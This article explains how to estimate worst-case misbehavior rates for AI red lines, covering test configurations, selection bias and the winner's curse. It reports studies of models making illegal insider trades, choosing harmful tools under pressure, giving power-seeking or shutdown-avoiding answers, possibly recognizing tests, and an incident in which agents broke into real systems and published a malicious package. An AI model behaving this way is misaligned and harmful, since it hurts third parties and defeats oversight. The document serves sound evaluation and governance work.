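# Worst-case misbehavior rates and selection bias in red lines for AI behavior

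## Red lines on AI behavior and why measured rates depend on the test setup

In AI governance, a red line is a limit that its supporters regard as non-negotiable. Some red lines restrict what people do with AI, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance. Others restrict the behavior of the AI system itself, whatever its user asks for. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of one of the Forum's expert councils, lists several behavioral red lines, including bans on AI systems copying themselves autonomously or breaking into computer systems. It asks that any prohibited behavior be "well-defined and measurable". An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, similarly calls for definitions precise enough to test whether a system will cross the line.

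A language model usually produces its output by random sampling, so the same model with the same instructions may behave well in one run and badly in the next. No finite number of clean runs can prove that the chance of a bad one is zero. A red line meant to be checked by testing therefore tends to set a maximum percentage of runs in which the model may misbehave, rather than ban the behavior outright.

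### Propensity red lines and capability thresholds

A limit of that form is a propensity red line, which restricts how often, or under what conditions, a model may show a specified kind of misbehavior. For example, if an AI assistant sorts messages for a chief executive, a propensity red line might allow it, in at most 5% of runs, to hide a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do. For example, a developer might promise to tighten its security once a model can guide an untrained person through making a known chemical weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organization METR, describes capability thresholds as points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards, and counts twelve developers with published safety policies. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier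 Model Forum, the industry's association, calls capability thresholds the most common type in such policies but acknowledges that capabilities are only an indirect proxy for risk. Numerical limits on misbehavior are still uncommon. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes existing thresholds and red lines as largely qualitative or capability-based.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a model can do from what it would do. In an example from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a system may communicate very well but have little tendency to manipulate anyone. Another system may be inclined to take harmful shortcuts that it is not yet skilled enough to carry out. To detect the second kind, Sehwag and colleagues gave models simulated tools for dangerous actions and observed whether the models used them.

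Each kind of limit also calls for different evidence. To show that a model has a capability, a tester can give it every assistance, and one convincing success is nearly enough. One bad run is much weaker evidence about a propensity. It shows that the rate is above zero, which nobody may have doubted, but not whether the rate is above 5%. Finding that out takes many runs, and somebody has to choose the conditions before the runs begin.

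### What a configuration is

Those conditions make up the configuration, or complete test setup. It includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the prompt for the particular task, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model act as an agent. It also includes the tools the model can call, the environment it works in, such as a simulated inbox, and the sampling settings. The best known of these settings is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. At zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely word, and at higher values it chooses less likely words more often.

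The misbehavior rate p(c) is the true probability that one run of the model under configuration c shows the named misbehavior. Nobody observes p(c) directly. Testers run the model repeatedly under c, and the measured rate is the share of those runs that a judge (a person or another model) counts as misbehavior.

p(c) can change substantially while the model stays the same. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested seven models on a published scenario in which a model can make an illegal trade on inside information. They used eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6, with nothing else in the setup changed. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to roughly 30%. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as temperature rose,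 and three other models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B) stayed at about zero at every temperature.

Suppose the limit on insider trading were 5% of runs. At temperature 0, DeepSeek made the trade in 16 of 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 8.5%, so the test doesn't show whether the model is above or below the limit. At temperature 0.6, its rate is ten times the limit. A tester who reported either figure as "DeepSeek's rate of insider trading" would be leaving out the temperature, which mattered most.

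Wording affects the rate even more than temperature in this scenario. Libert and colleagues also changed the company's name, the names of the tools, the formatting and the phrasing of the messages, while keeping the decision and its trade-offs the same. Llama 3.3 70B made the illegal trade in none of 300 runs under some variants and in 88.7% of runs under another. Chance explains little of that gap, because with 300 runs the standard error of a measured rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is at most about 3 percentage points. The three models with no violations in the temperature test had none here either. Libert and colleagues note that these models may be robustly well behaved or may have learned to recognize a well-known test.

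These are mostly models from 2025, but newer models show the same sensitivity. The main part of the same study tested nine models, most of them newer, on three new dilemmas, each in five paraphrases and at five levels of stakes. Between paraphrases of one dilemma at the same stakes, the rate of choosing a given action differed by up to 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 97 for GPT-5.4. Both options in these dilemmas were morally defensible, so the figures are not misbehavior rates, but they show that rewording alone can take a model from almost never choosing an action to almost always choosing it.

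Tool names can have a comparable effect. Sehwag and colleagues gave each model two tools that could complete the same task, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors, and messages put the model under increasing pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on their measure of how often a model turns to the harmful tool. When they gave that tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warning the same, the score rose to 59.3%.

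Not every detail of a setup matters this much. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute varied twelve features independently across 23 models and 11 environments, collecting more than 600,000 runs for *Propensity Inference*. The largest effects came from stating a goal for the model, putting that goal in conflict with what the humans wanted, and telling the model to act independently or to avoid misaligned behavior. The label that marked off the model's reasoning had hardly any effect. *Propensity Inference* expresses effects as changes in odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 5% to about 10%. If the limit is 5%, even this moderate effect can push a model over it, by raising its rate from 3% to nearly 6%.

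A phrase like "the model's misbehavior rate" has no definite meaning until someone names a configuration, or a rule for combining the rates from several. One rule is to average the rates over ordinary use. Another is to take the highest rate among all the configurations that could come up, which is called the worst-case rate.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

In statistics, the estimand is the quantity someone wants to know, the estimator is the procedure for working it out from data, and the estimate is the resulting number. For example, someone who wants to know how warm a bedroom is at midnight in July (the estimand) might read a thermometer on five nights and average the readings (the estimator), and get 24 degrees (the estimate).

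Now suppose we want to know how warm the hottest room in the building gets. The bedroom's average no longer answers the question. We could put a cheap thermometer in every room and take the highest reading, but that reading may come from the hottest room or from the thermometer that errs furthest on the high side, so this method can systematically overestimate the temperature.

AI testers run into the same problem with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates two quantities that testers often report as a single accuracy score: how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. A reader who sees only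 the score cannot tell whether it supports a conclusion about the benchmark or about the wider population. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the two quantities on the same data. The margin of error is wider for the second because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the benchmark do not differ clearly on the wider population.

### A red line at 5% and a search over 200 configurations

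Testers have good reasons to look for misbehavior in more than one setup. The behavior is often rare. In the first versions of their tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases, and had to modify the environments until some appeared. The essay on the OECD's site argues that statistical error bounds are not enough, because people deliberately search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Testers who take this seriously try many configurations and focus mostly on the worst result.

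Suppose a red line allows a model to show some named misbehavior in no more than 5% of runs. The figures in this example are invented, but the procedure is common. A team tests 200 configurations with different prompts, tools and temperatures, and runs the model 50 times under each, for 10,000 runs in all. Under one configuration, the judge counts 8 bad runs out of 50, a measured rate of 16%, and no other configuration scores higher. The team reports only the 16%. The found configuration is the one with the highest measured rate at the end of a search, and the reported maximum is that rate, taken from the same runs that singled out the configuration.

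One interpretation of the 16% is that the model has crossed the line in the worst case, because in at least one setup it could encounter, it misbehaves about three times as often as the limit allows. This is easy to believe, since changing a single setting in the insider trading experiments raised the model's true rate from a few percent to more than half. Under this interpretation, the team needed the search to find the problem and would have missed it by testing only one typical configuration.

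The 16% may also be largely an effect of picking the highest of 200 noisy numbers. With only 50 runs, a configuration with a true rate of exactly 5% will produce 0 to 5 bad runs about 96% of the time, for a measured rate of 0% to 10%, and more than 5 bad runs about 4% of the time. Testing 200 configurations gives 200 chances for an unlucky batch, and the team reported the highest rate. Even if all 200 had the same true rate, at the limit or somewhat below it, one of them would still have the highest measured rate. How high that rate would be depends on the number of configurations and the number of runs under each.

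Both readings can be partly right, because the configuration the team found may be worse than most while its measured rate still overstates its true rate. A developer that mistakes noise for a real problem may hold back a model that complies, while dismissing a real problem as noise may lead it to release a model that does not. The 16% figure alone does little to help a developer avoid either error, because the team has not reported the other 199 measured rates or rerun the configuration it found.

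## The misbehavior rate under the worst reachable configuration

The team that reported 16% was looking for the setup in which its model behaves worst. We can't judge how good an estimate of the worst-case rate 16% is until we decide which setups count.

The reachable set, R, contains the configurations that a red line treats as possible in use, including any that adversaries or accidents could bring about if the line covers them. The worst-case rate is the highest misbehavior rate of any configuration in that set:

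worst-case rate = max p(c), over all configurations c in R

A highest rate does not always exist. Suppose each sentence added to a prompt raises the rate, to 90%, then 99%, then 99.9%, and so on, without ever reaching 100%. No single prompt is then the worst, so the worst-case rate is the supremum, the smallest number that none of the rates exceeds (here 100%). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) handles this case the same way in a framework for comparing ways of optimizing a language model's score. The distinction rarely matters in practice, because a real model can read only a limited amount of text at once and the number of possible prompts is therefore finite, though enormous.

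The worst-case rate does not depend on who tests the model, how they search or what budget they have. If one team finds a configuration with a true rate of 16% and another team, testing the same model over the same set of configurations, finds nothing above 4%, the worst-case rate is still at least 16% for both. Wahi similarly distinguishes what a class of systems can do in principle from what a particular optimizer reliably finds.

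Adding configurations to R can raise the worst-case rate but never lower it. In the insider trading scenario, with the wording fixed, DeepSeek V3.1 would have a worst-case rate of about 5% if a company offered it only at temperature 0. If customers could choose the temperature, the rate would be at least about 53%, even though the model would be the same. A developer can therefore lower its worst-case rate by withdrawing an option as well as by retraining the model.

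### What the reachable set might include

The smallest plausible set of reachable configurations contains only the settings the developer ships, such as the standard system prompt and the default temperature. Even this set is large, because users type whatever they like, and it changes over time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For many kinds of misbehavior, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of that variation.

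Businesses that build products on a model usually write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so the reachable configurations include everything these customers can choose. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, imitated this variety by generating 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, they gave the model multiple-choice questions with answers such as gaining power or avoiding being shut down. They were concerned that an instruction written without any intent to cause misbehavior, such as to act as a health assistant, might make a power-seeking answer more likely.

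The set of reachable configurations should include jailbreaks if the red line is meant to hold against hostile users. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes a general defense against jailbreaks as currently unattainable, so anyone with access to a model can change its behavior drastically.

If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), other people can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that even with the company's own training tools, the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach its "High" capability level in either domain.

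That result is about capability. A limit on misbehavior is difficult to apply to retrained models, because someone who can retrain a model can train it to misbehave. The definition of a configuration so far also assumes fixed weights. A red line that covers fine-tuning must either include the permitted weight changes in that definition or treat each fine-tuned version as a different model.

Accidental configurations are the hardest to list because nobody chooses them. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended scope.

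More ordinary faults can also cause misbehavior. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) put AI agents in seven scenarios in which something in their environment failed, with no attacker involved. Misbehavior of medium or high severity occurred in 173 of 221 combinations of behavior, model and agent software. A combination was counted if the behavior appeared at all, so the resulting 78% is not a misbehavior rate under any configuration. The result does show that a reachable set containing only working tools and error-free environments would leave out conditions in which agents misbehave.

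### The objection that the maximum is always near 100%

One objection to the worst-case rate is that it can't distinguish carefully trained models from carelessly trained ones. If the set of reachable configurations R includes every possible prompt, it includes prompts that tell the model to misbehave, and a model that follows instructions will often do so. The maximum misbehavior rate is then close to 100% for every model, so all of them would fail a 5% limit.

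A theorem supports the objection even when the model has learned to refuse. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, within their framework, if a model has a nonzero probability of showing a behavior, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the length of the prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, an ill-behaved one with a small weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. Each sentence in the prompt that is typical of the ill-behaved source shifts weight toward it.

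Suppose, using invented figures, that α is 0.1%, so the odds of the ill-behaved source are 1 to 999, and that each such sentence multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The ill-behaved source then has slightly more than half the weight after seven sentences and about 96% after ten. If further training reduced α a thousandfold, an attacker would need only about seven more sentences to reach the same weight. Wolf and colleagues also found preliminary signs that a common kind of safety training makes the two sources easier to tell apart, in which case each sentence shifts the weights further. With a protective system prompt, the attacker needs more sentences but can still succeed.

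The theorem assumes that the two sources stay distinguishable from one sentence to the next and that the prompt fits within the amount of text the model can read. The model's behavior approaches that of the ill-behaved source, so the misbehavior rate approaches 100% only if that source nearly always misbehaves. Still, a few hundred clean runs do little to rule out the theorem's starting condition, since zero cases in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

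A careful definition of the misbehavior in the red line answers part of the objection. If a chief executive tells her assistant to hide messages that recommend discontinuing the assistant, it follows her wishes by hiding them, and a reasonable judge would not count those runs as misbehavior. The rest of the objection is correct, but only for the set of all possible prompts. Over a smaller set, the worst-case rate can be 0.1% for one model and 60% for another, so the definition is useful as long as R excludes some prompts.

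### Restricting the set

One restriction is to exclude configurations that instruct the model to misbehave. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a rule into an automated search for violations of twelve principles, such as that an assistant should not encourage illegal behavior. A separate model scored how directly each query asked for a violation, and the search gave the lowest possible score to queries that asked too directly. The remaining queries could still cause violations. For example, GPT-4.1 Mini recommended an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick when asked for a list of prison survival tools.

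The incidents at Anthropic are a hard case for this rule. The models' instructions were to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret, as is normal in a security exercise. The instructions did not include attacking real companies, but they also did not specify which systems were off limits. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it.

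Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. The rule "no instruction to misbehave" has two reasonable readings. If it excludes every request for a cyberattack, none of these runs count, and Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for one. If it excludes only requests to harm real third parties, the worst-case rate for Mythos 5 is at least about 80%.

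The rule also needs some limit on pressure. The pressure messages in the tests by Sehwag and colleagues never asked for misbehavior, so the rule allows these configurations. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that pressure that adapts to the model's responses could reveal even stronger tendencies to misuse tools. A tester could keep increasing the pressure indefinitely without giving a forbidden instruction.

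Another restriction is a minimum share of use. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define a failure mode as a group of queries that makes up at least a share ε of all use and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. Applied to misbehavior, the quantity becomes:

worst rate at minimum share ε = max of the average p(c) within a group G, over all groups G with at least a share ε of use

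Prompts need to be grouped because almost any exact prompt is too rare to reach a minimum share. Rahn and colleagues search for categories of queries, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, for much the same reason. A specially optimized prompt may never appear again, but new users will keep asking questions in the same category.

A minimum share can exclude something rare but very damaging. Anthropic's widest search for similar incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and testing, and found only the same four incidents, comprising seven runs. That is about 1.5 runs in 100 million, far below any minimum share that a tester could check by ordinary sampling. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion a day, a situation that comes up once in a million queries still occurs 1,000 times a day.

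The rule also requires someone to know how people use the model. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's data, but they excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that calls the model directly. A configuration that occurs only in the excluded data would have a share of zero in their sample, however common it was.

A red line can instead specify an adversary, including the attacker's access, skills and allowed number of attempts. In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who wanted instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used another model to generate 100,000 queries per substance, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the answers. This defines the adversary precisely, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers do adapt.

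An attacker who can try many times is a harder case. Suppose no prompt available to the attacker makes the model misbehave in more than 1% of runs, well within a 5% limit. If the attacker tries a prompt that works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 tries it is over 99%. The worst-case rate per run is still 1%, but anyone who cares whether the attacker succeeds would want to count the whole series of attempts as one run.

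### Five quantities that differ from the worst-case rate

Readers can mistake several other quantities in a report for a worst-case rate. In the formulas below, D is the distribution of configurations in real use, and E is the average over all sources of randomness.

**Average rate.** This is the share of all runs in real use that go wrong:

average rate = E[p(c)], with c drawn from D

*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to estimate this rate when it is too small to find by ordinary sampling. Williams and colleagues estimated misbehavior rates more directly. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the reply was bad. Their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4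 was on one form of cheating, which they predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. They regard their method as a way to estimate ordinary frequencies and still recommend stress tests for situations that users rarely create.

**High quantile.** This is the rate that only a small fraction of configurations reach. Jones and colleagues write it as Q(n), the threshold for the worst 1/n of cases:

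the share of use in which p(c) ≥ Q(n) is 1/n

Q(100) is thus the 99th percentile. A limit on it would not limit the misbehavior rate in the worst 1% of configurations. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea for image recognition in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, training classifiers to withstand most small changes to an image rather than all of them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives one reason to prefer this goal. Learning to withstand most changes can require no more data than ordinary training, while withstanding all of them can require arbitrarily large amounts.

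The **found configuration's true rate** is p(ĉ), where ĉ is the configuration that a search returns. If the search stays within R, p(ĉ) cannot exceed the worst-case rate, and the amount by which it falls below that rate is the search shortfall. p(ĉ) also differs from the measured rate that made ĉ stand out, which noise tends to inflate.

**Search-procedure rate.** A second search with the same method might return a different configuration. The search-procedure rate is the average true rate of whatever a stated method returns with a stated budget B:

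search-procedure rate = E[p(ĉ)], over repeated searches with budget B

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the equivalent for benchmark scores. Developers often try many prompts on a benchmark and report the score of the best one. The paper instead considers the performance to expect on new questions if someone reran the whole search with the same budget and used whatever prompt it returned. This measure is useful to a developer who will use that prompt. A red-line tester does not plan to deploy the misbehaving configuration, so the search-procedure rate describes what the test is expected to find, which depends on the tester's method as much as on the model.

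Experiments by Rahn and colleagues show how much the search method can affect the violations found in the same models. They compared two targeted searches with one that picked categories at random from natural queries, which they liken to simulating a deployment. Both targeted searches found categories with worse violations than the random search did, across all the models and principles they tested.

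**Worst of n configurations drawn from real use.** Jones and colleagues call this the worst-query risk:

worst-query risk = max of p(c₁), …, p(cₙ), with each cᵢ drawn from D

The highest misbehavior rate among n configurations sampled from actual use varies from sample to sample, and it tends to grow with n because a larger deployment includes more unusual situations. It leaves out configurations that are reachable but never come up in use. A search that optimizes prompts can cover those too, but Jones and colleagues warn that it can find behavior too rare to occur in practice, and can also miss behavior by searching the wrong kind of input or stopping too early.

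Worst-query risk concerns the rate under the worst of the n configurations, not whether anything goes wrong. For that, Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk, the probability of at least one bad run if the model runs once under each:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(c₁)) × … × (1 − p(cₙ))

Aggregate risk can be high even when every individual rate is low, as with the patient attacker.

### An example with 1,000 configurations

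Suppose the reachable set contains 1,000 configurations, all equally common in use. The true misbehavior rate is 1% under 990 of them, 10% under nine, and 60% under the last one. Suppose also that testing a configuration reveals its true rate without noise.

The average rate is (990 × 1% + 9 × 10% + 1 × 60%) / 1,000, or 1.14%, and the worst-case rate is 60%. The model would pass a 5% limit on the average rate but fail the same limit on the worst-case rate, which is twelve times too high.

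Suppose a team picks 100 different configurations at random and keeps the worst. The team has a 10% chance of including the 60% configuration, about a 55% chance of missing it but including at least one of the nine at 10%, and about a 35% chance of finding only configurations at 1%. The search-procedure rate is the average over these outcomes, 0.10 × 60% + 0.55 × 10% + 0.35 × 1%, or roughly 12%, although no individual search returns 12% because no configuration has that rate.

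| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Average rate | 1.14% |
| 99th percentile, Q(100) | 10% |
| Worst rate at a minimum share of 1% | 15% |
| Worst-case rate | 60% |
| Found configuration's true rate, after a random search of 100 | 1%, 10% or 60% |
| Search-procedure rate, random search of 100 | about 12% |
| Worst of 100 configurations drawn from use, on average | about 11.5% |
| Aggregate risk over 100 runs, on average | about 68% |

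The 15% is the average misbehavior rate over the ten worst configurations, which together make up 1% of use. The worst rate among 100 configurations drawn from use is slightly lower than the search-procedure rate because the same configuration can be drawn twice, while the team never tests one twice.

Those two figures are close only because all the configurations are equally common. If the 60% configuration came up once in a million uses, and the others shared the rest equally, the average rate would fall to about 1.08%, and the worst of 100 configurations drawn from use would average about 6%. The worst-case rate would still be 60%, and the search-procedure rate would still be about 12% because the team's random search picks from the list of configurations regardless of how often people use them.

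The search-procedure rate also depends heavily on how many configurations the team tests. It equals the average rate, 1.14%, with one configuration, rises to about 2.4% with ten and 35% with 500, and reaches 60% only with all 1,000. If teams each tested 100 configurations of the same model, about a third would find nothing above 1% and could honestly report finding no violation of a 5% limit, while the rest would find a configuration at 10% or 60%.

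## How searching for the highest rate inflates the number reported

A search-procedure rate is an average of true rates, but the team that reported 16% had only measured rates, and picked the highest of 200. Each measured rate is unbiased, meaning that if the team repeated a configuration's test many times, the results would average out to that configuration's true rate. The highest of the 200 is usually biased upward.

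### Why the highest measurement is too high on average

Suppose two configurations both have a true rate of 5%, and, for simplicity, that a test of either one gives 3% or 7% with equal probability. Each test is right on average. A tester who reports the higher of the two results will report 3% a quarter of the time, when both tests come out low, and 7% otherwise. Choosing the higher result therefore raises the average report to 6%, one percentage point above the true rate.

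Let m(c) be the measured rate of configuration c, and let c* be the tested configuration with the highest true rate.

1. Each measurement is unbiased, so E[m(c)] = p(c) for every c.
2. In any one search, the highest measured rate is at least m(c*), because c* is one of the configurations measured.
3. Averaging over many repeated searches gives E[max m(c)] ≥ E[m(c*)] = p(c*) = max p(c).

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves this result and shows that the two sides are equal exactly when every configuration with the highest true rate also gets the highest measured rate every time. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the same inequality from Jensen's inequality, a standard result that applies to convex functions such as the maximum.

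The reported rate overstates the found configuration's true rate by at least as much as it overstates p(c*), because that true rate can't be higher than p(c*). The argument assumes that the team settles its list of configurations before it sees any results.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through their examples. Research on language models more often uses the name winner's curse, which comes from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most.

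### Two worlds with the same search

How much this matters to the team depends on the true rates behind its 200 measurements. Two invented cases show the range.

In world A, all 200 configurations have a true rate of 2%, so the model complies with the 5% limit everywhere. With 50 runs, a configuration has a 92.2% chance of producing at most two bad runs, a measured rate of at most 4%. Three bad runs give 6%, over the limit. That is fairly unlikely for any one configuration, but the chance that all 200 produce at most two bad runs is 0.922²⁰⁰, less than one in ten million, so the search will practically always report a rate above 5%.

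The highest count among the 200 is almost certainly at least three bad runs out of 50. It is at least four in 97.2% of searches, at least five in 47.4%, at least six in 9.1%, at least seven in 1.2% and at least eight in 0.1%. Adding these chances to three gives an average highest count of 4.55, so the average reported rate is 9.1%.

A confidence interval does not help if the team calculates it as if it had tested only one configuration. For four bad runs in 50, the standard 95% interval starts at 2.2%. In 97% of searches in world A, the interval around the reported maximum would therefore exclude the true rate of 2%.

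In world B, one configuration has a true rate of 30% and the other 199 have 2%. The bad configuration produces 15 bad runs on average, while the highest count among the others is usually four or five. The bad configuration has the highest count in more than 99.9% of searches, and the reported maximum averages 30.0%, less than a thousandth of a percentage point above the true rate. A single report can still be far from the true rate, since the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, but it is about as likely to be too low as too high.

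The procedure was the same in both worlds, but dismissing a result because "you tried 200 prompts and reported the worst" would be right in world A and wrong in world B. Searching makes an artifact possible, but its size depends on whether the top configuration's rate exceeds the rest by more than the noise.

We can use the other 199 measurements to help tell world A from world B. In world A, we would expect about 73 configurations with no bad runs, 74 with one, 37 with two, 12 with three and a few with more, so the reported maximum is the end of a smooth tail. In world B, there is a large gap between the top configuration and the runner-up.

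The team's own result of 16%, or 8 bad runs out of 50, is very unlikely in world A, where only 0.13% of searches would find a maximum that high. But suppose all 200 configurations had a true rate of exactly 5%, the highest the limit allows. The observed maximum would then average 15.1%, and it would be 16% or more in 47% of searches. If the true rate were 4%, it would be that high in about 14% of searches. The team's result is therefore good evidence that some configurations have true rates above 2%, but a model that never exceeds the limit could easily have produced it.

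Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, found the same contrast in simulations. They picked the candidate with the highest of several noisy measurements and calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for its true value. When no candidate was truly better than the others, the interval contained that value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. It did so in 78% when the differences between candidates were medium and in 89% when they were large.

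In another of their simulations, one candidate stood four standard errors above the rest. The ordinary interval contained the winner's true value 94% of the time when that candidate won, but never when a different candidate won. This is a problem for red-line testers because the interval fails when the search has picked the wrong configuration.

### What determines the size of the bias

The table shows what happens in world A if the team changes the size of its search. Every configuration has a true rate of 2%.

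| Configurations tested | Runs under each | Average reported maximum | Searches reporting more than 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2.0% | 8% |
| 10 | 50 | 5.4% | 56% |
| 200 | 50 | 9.1% | almost all |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10.8% | almost all |
| 200 | 200 | 5.2% | 40% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 3.3% | almost none |

**Number of configurations.** The bias grows fastest over the first few configurations. Ten are enough to push the average reported rate over the limit, while going from 200 to 1,000 adds less than two points. Smith and Winkler calculated that when true values are equal and errors follow a normal distribution, the bias is 0.56 standard errors for two candidates, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It is about 2.75 for 200 and 3.24 for 1,000.

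These multiples are too small for rare misbehavior. The standard error in world A is 1.98 points, so the normal formula predicts an average reported rate of about 7.4%, while the correct figure is 9.1%. The formula is too low because measured rates near zero have a lopsided distribution, in which they can rise much further above 2% than they can fall below it.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs per configuration, so four times as many runs should roughly halve the bias. In the table, going from 50 runs to 200 cuts the overstatement from 7.1 points to 3.2.

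**Closeness of the true rates.** Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced, with a standard error of 1 for each estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces the incorrect figures in their original paper. The average overstatement of the chosen option is 0.85 when all three true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The chance of picking the truly best option rises from 33% when the values are equal to 98% when they are three standard errors apart.

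A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, combines these three influences. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and each measurement has its own normal error with standard deviation e, the winner's overstatement is on average:

overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here κ is the multiple for the number of candidates, which is 2.75 for 200 candidates. Suppose 200 configurations have true rates around 20% and the team runs each 400 times, so e is about 2 points. If the true rates are all equal (s = 0), the overstatement is 5.5 points. It falls to 3.9 points if the true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, and to 1.7 points if s is 6 points.

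The bias depends on how the errors are correlated. In the example with two configurations at 5%, if the two tests always err in the same direction, both give 3% or both give 7%, so the higher result averages 5% and there is no bias. If they always err in opposite directions, one of them always gives 7%, and the bias doubles to two points. An error that all candidates share doesn't affect which one has the highest measured rate, so Hu and Tang's e includes only the part that differs between them.

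This inflation is usually smaller in benchmark testing, because testers score every prompt on the same questions, and a set of questions that is easy for one prompt tends to be easy for the others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. That estimate needs some caution, because the same preprint reports an overstatement of 8.8 accuracy points for the best of 100 prompts on 100 questions. With 100 questions, the standard error can't exceed 5 points, so 3.5 independent draws would produce only about 5 points of bias.

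A red-line search may not have the correlated errors that reduce this inflation. If each configuration has its own task prompt and the team samples its runs separately, the random errors are independent, as in world A. They become correlated if the team averages each system prompt's rate over the same set of scenarios. A judge that makes the same mistakes everywhere also produces shared errors, but those affect retesting differently.

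There is also an upper bound on the bias that holds for errors of any shape. Van Hasselt quotes it from a 1985 paper by Aven. For k configurations:

bias ≤ √( (k − 1)/k × sum of the k error variances )

If all the standard errors equal σ, the bound simplifies to σ√(k − 1). In world A, this is 5.9 points for ten configurations, where the actual bias is 3.4, and 28 points for 200 configurations, where the actual bias is 7.1. The bound is too loose for correcting a reported maximum, but it shows that the bias approaches zero as the number of runs under each configuration grows.

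### Selection artifact and search shortfall

So far the team has tested every configuration that matters. A real search covers a tiny part of the reachable set, and it may miss the worst configuration altogether. We can split the total error into two parts by subtracting and adding p(ĉ), the found configuration's true rate:

reported maximum − worst-case rate = [reported maximum − p(ĉ)] + [p(ĉ) − worst-case rate]

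The first bracket is the selection artifact. It can be negative in a particular search, but on average it is zero or positive if the list of configurations is fixed in advance. The second bracket is the search shortfall, written here as zero or a negative number.

Berman and colleagues derive the same identity for experiments that compare versions of a product or policy. They call the selection artifact the "selective winner's curse" and the total error the "global winner's curse". Decision theorists call the shortfall "regret", the loss from picking something other than the best option.

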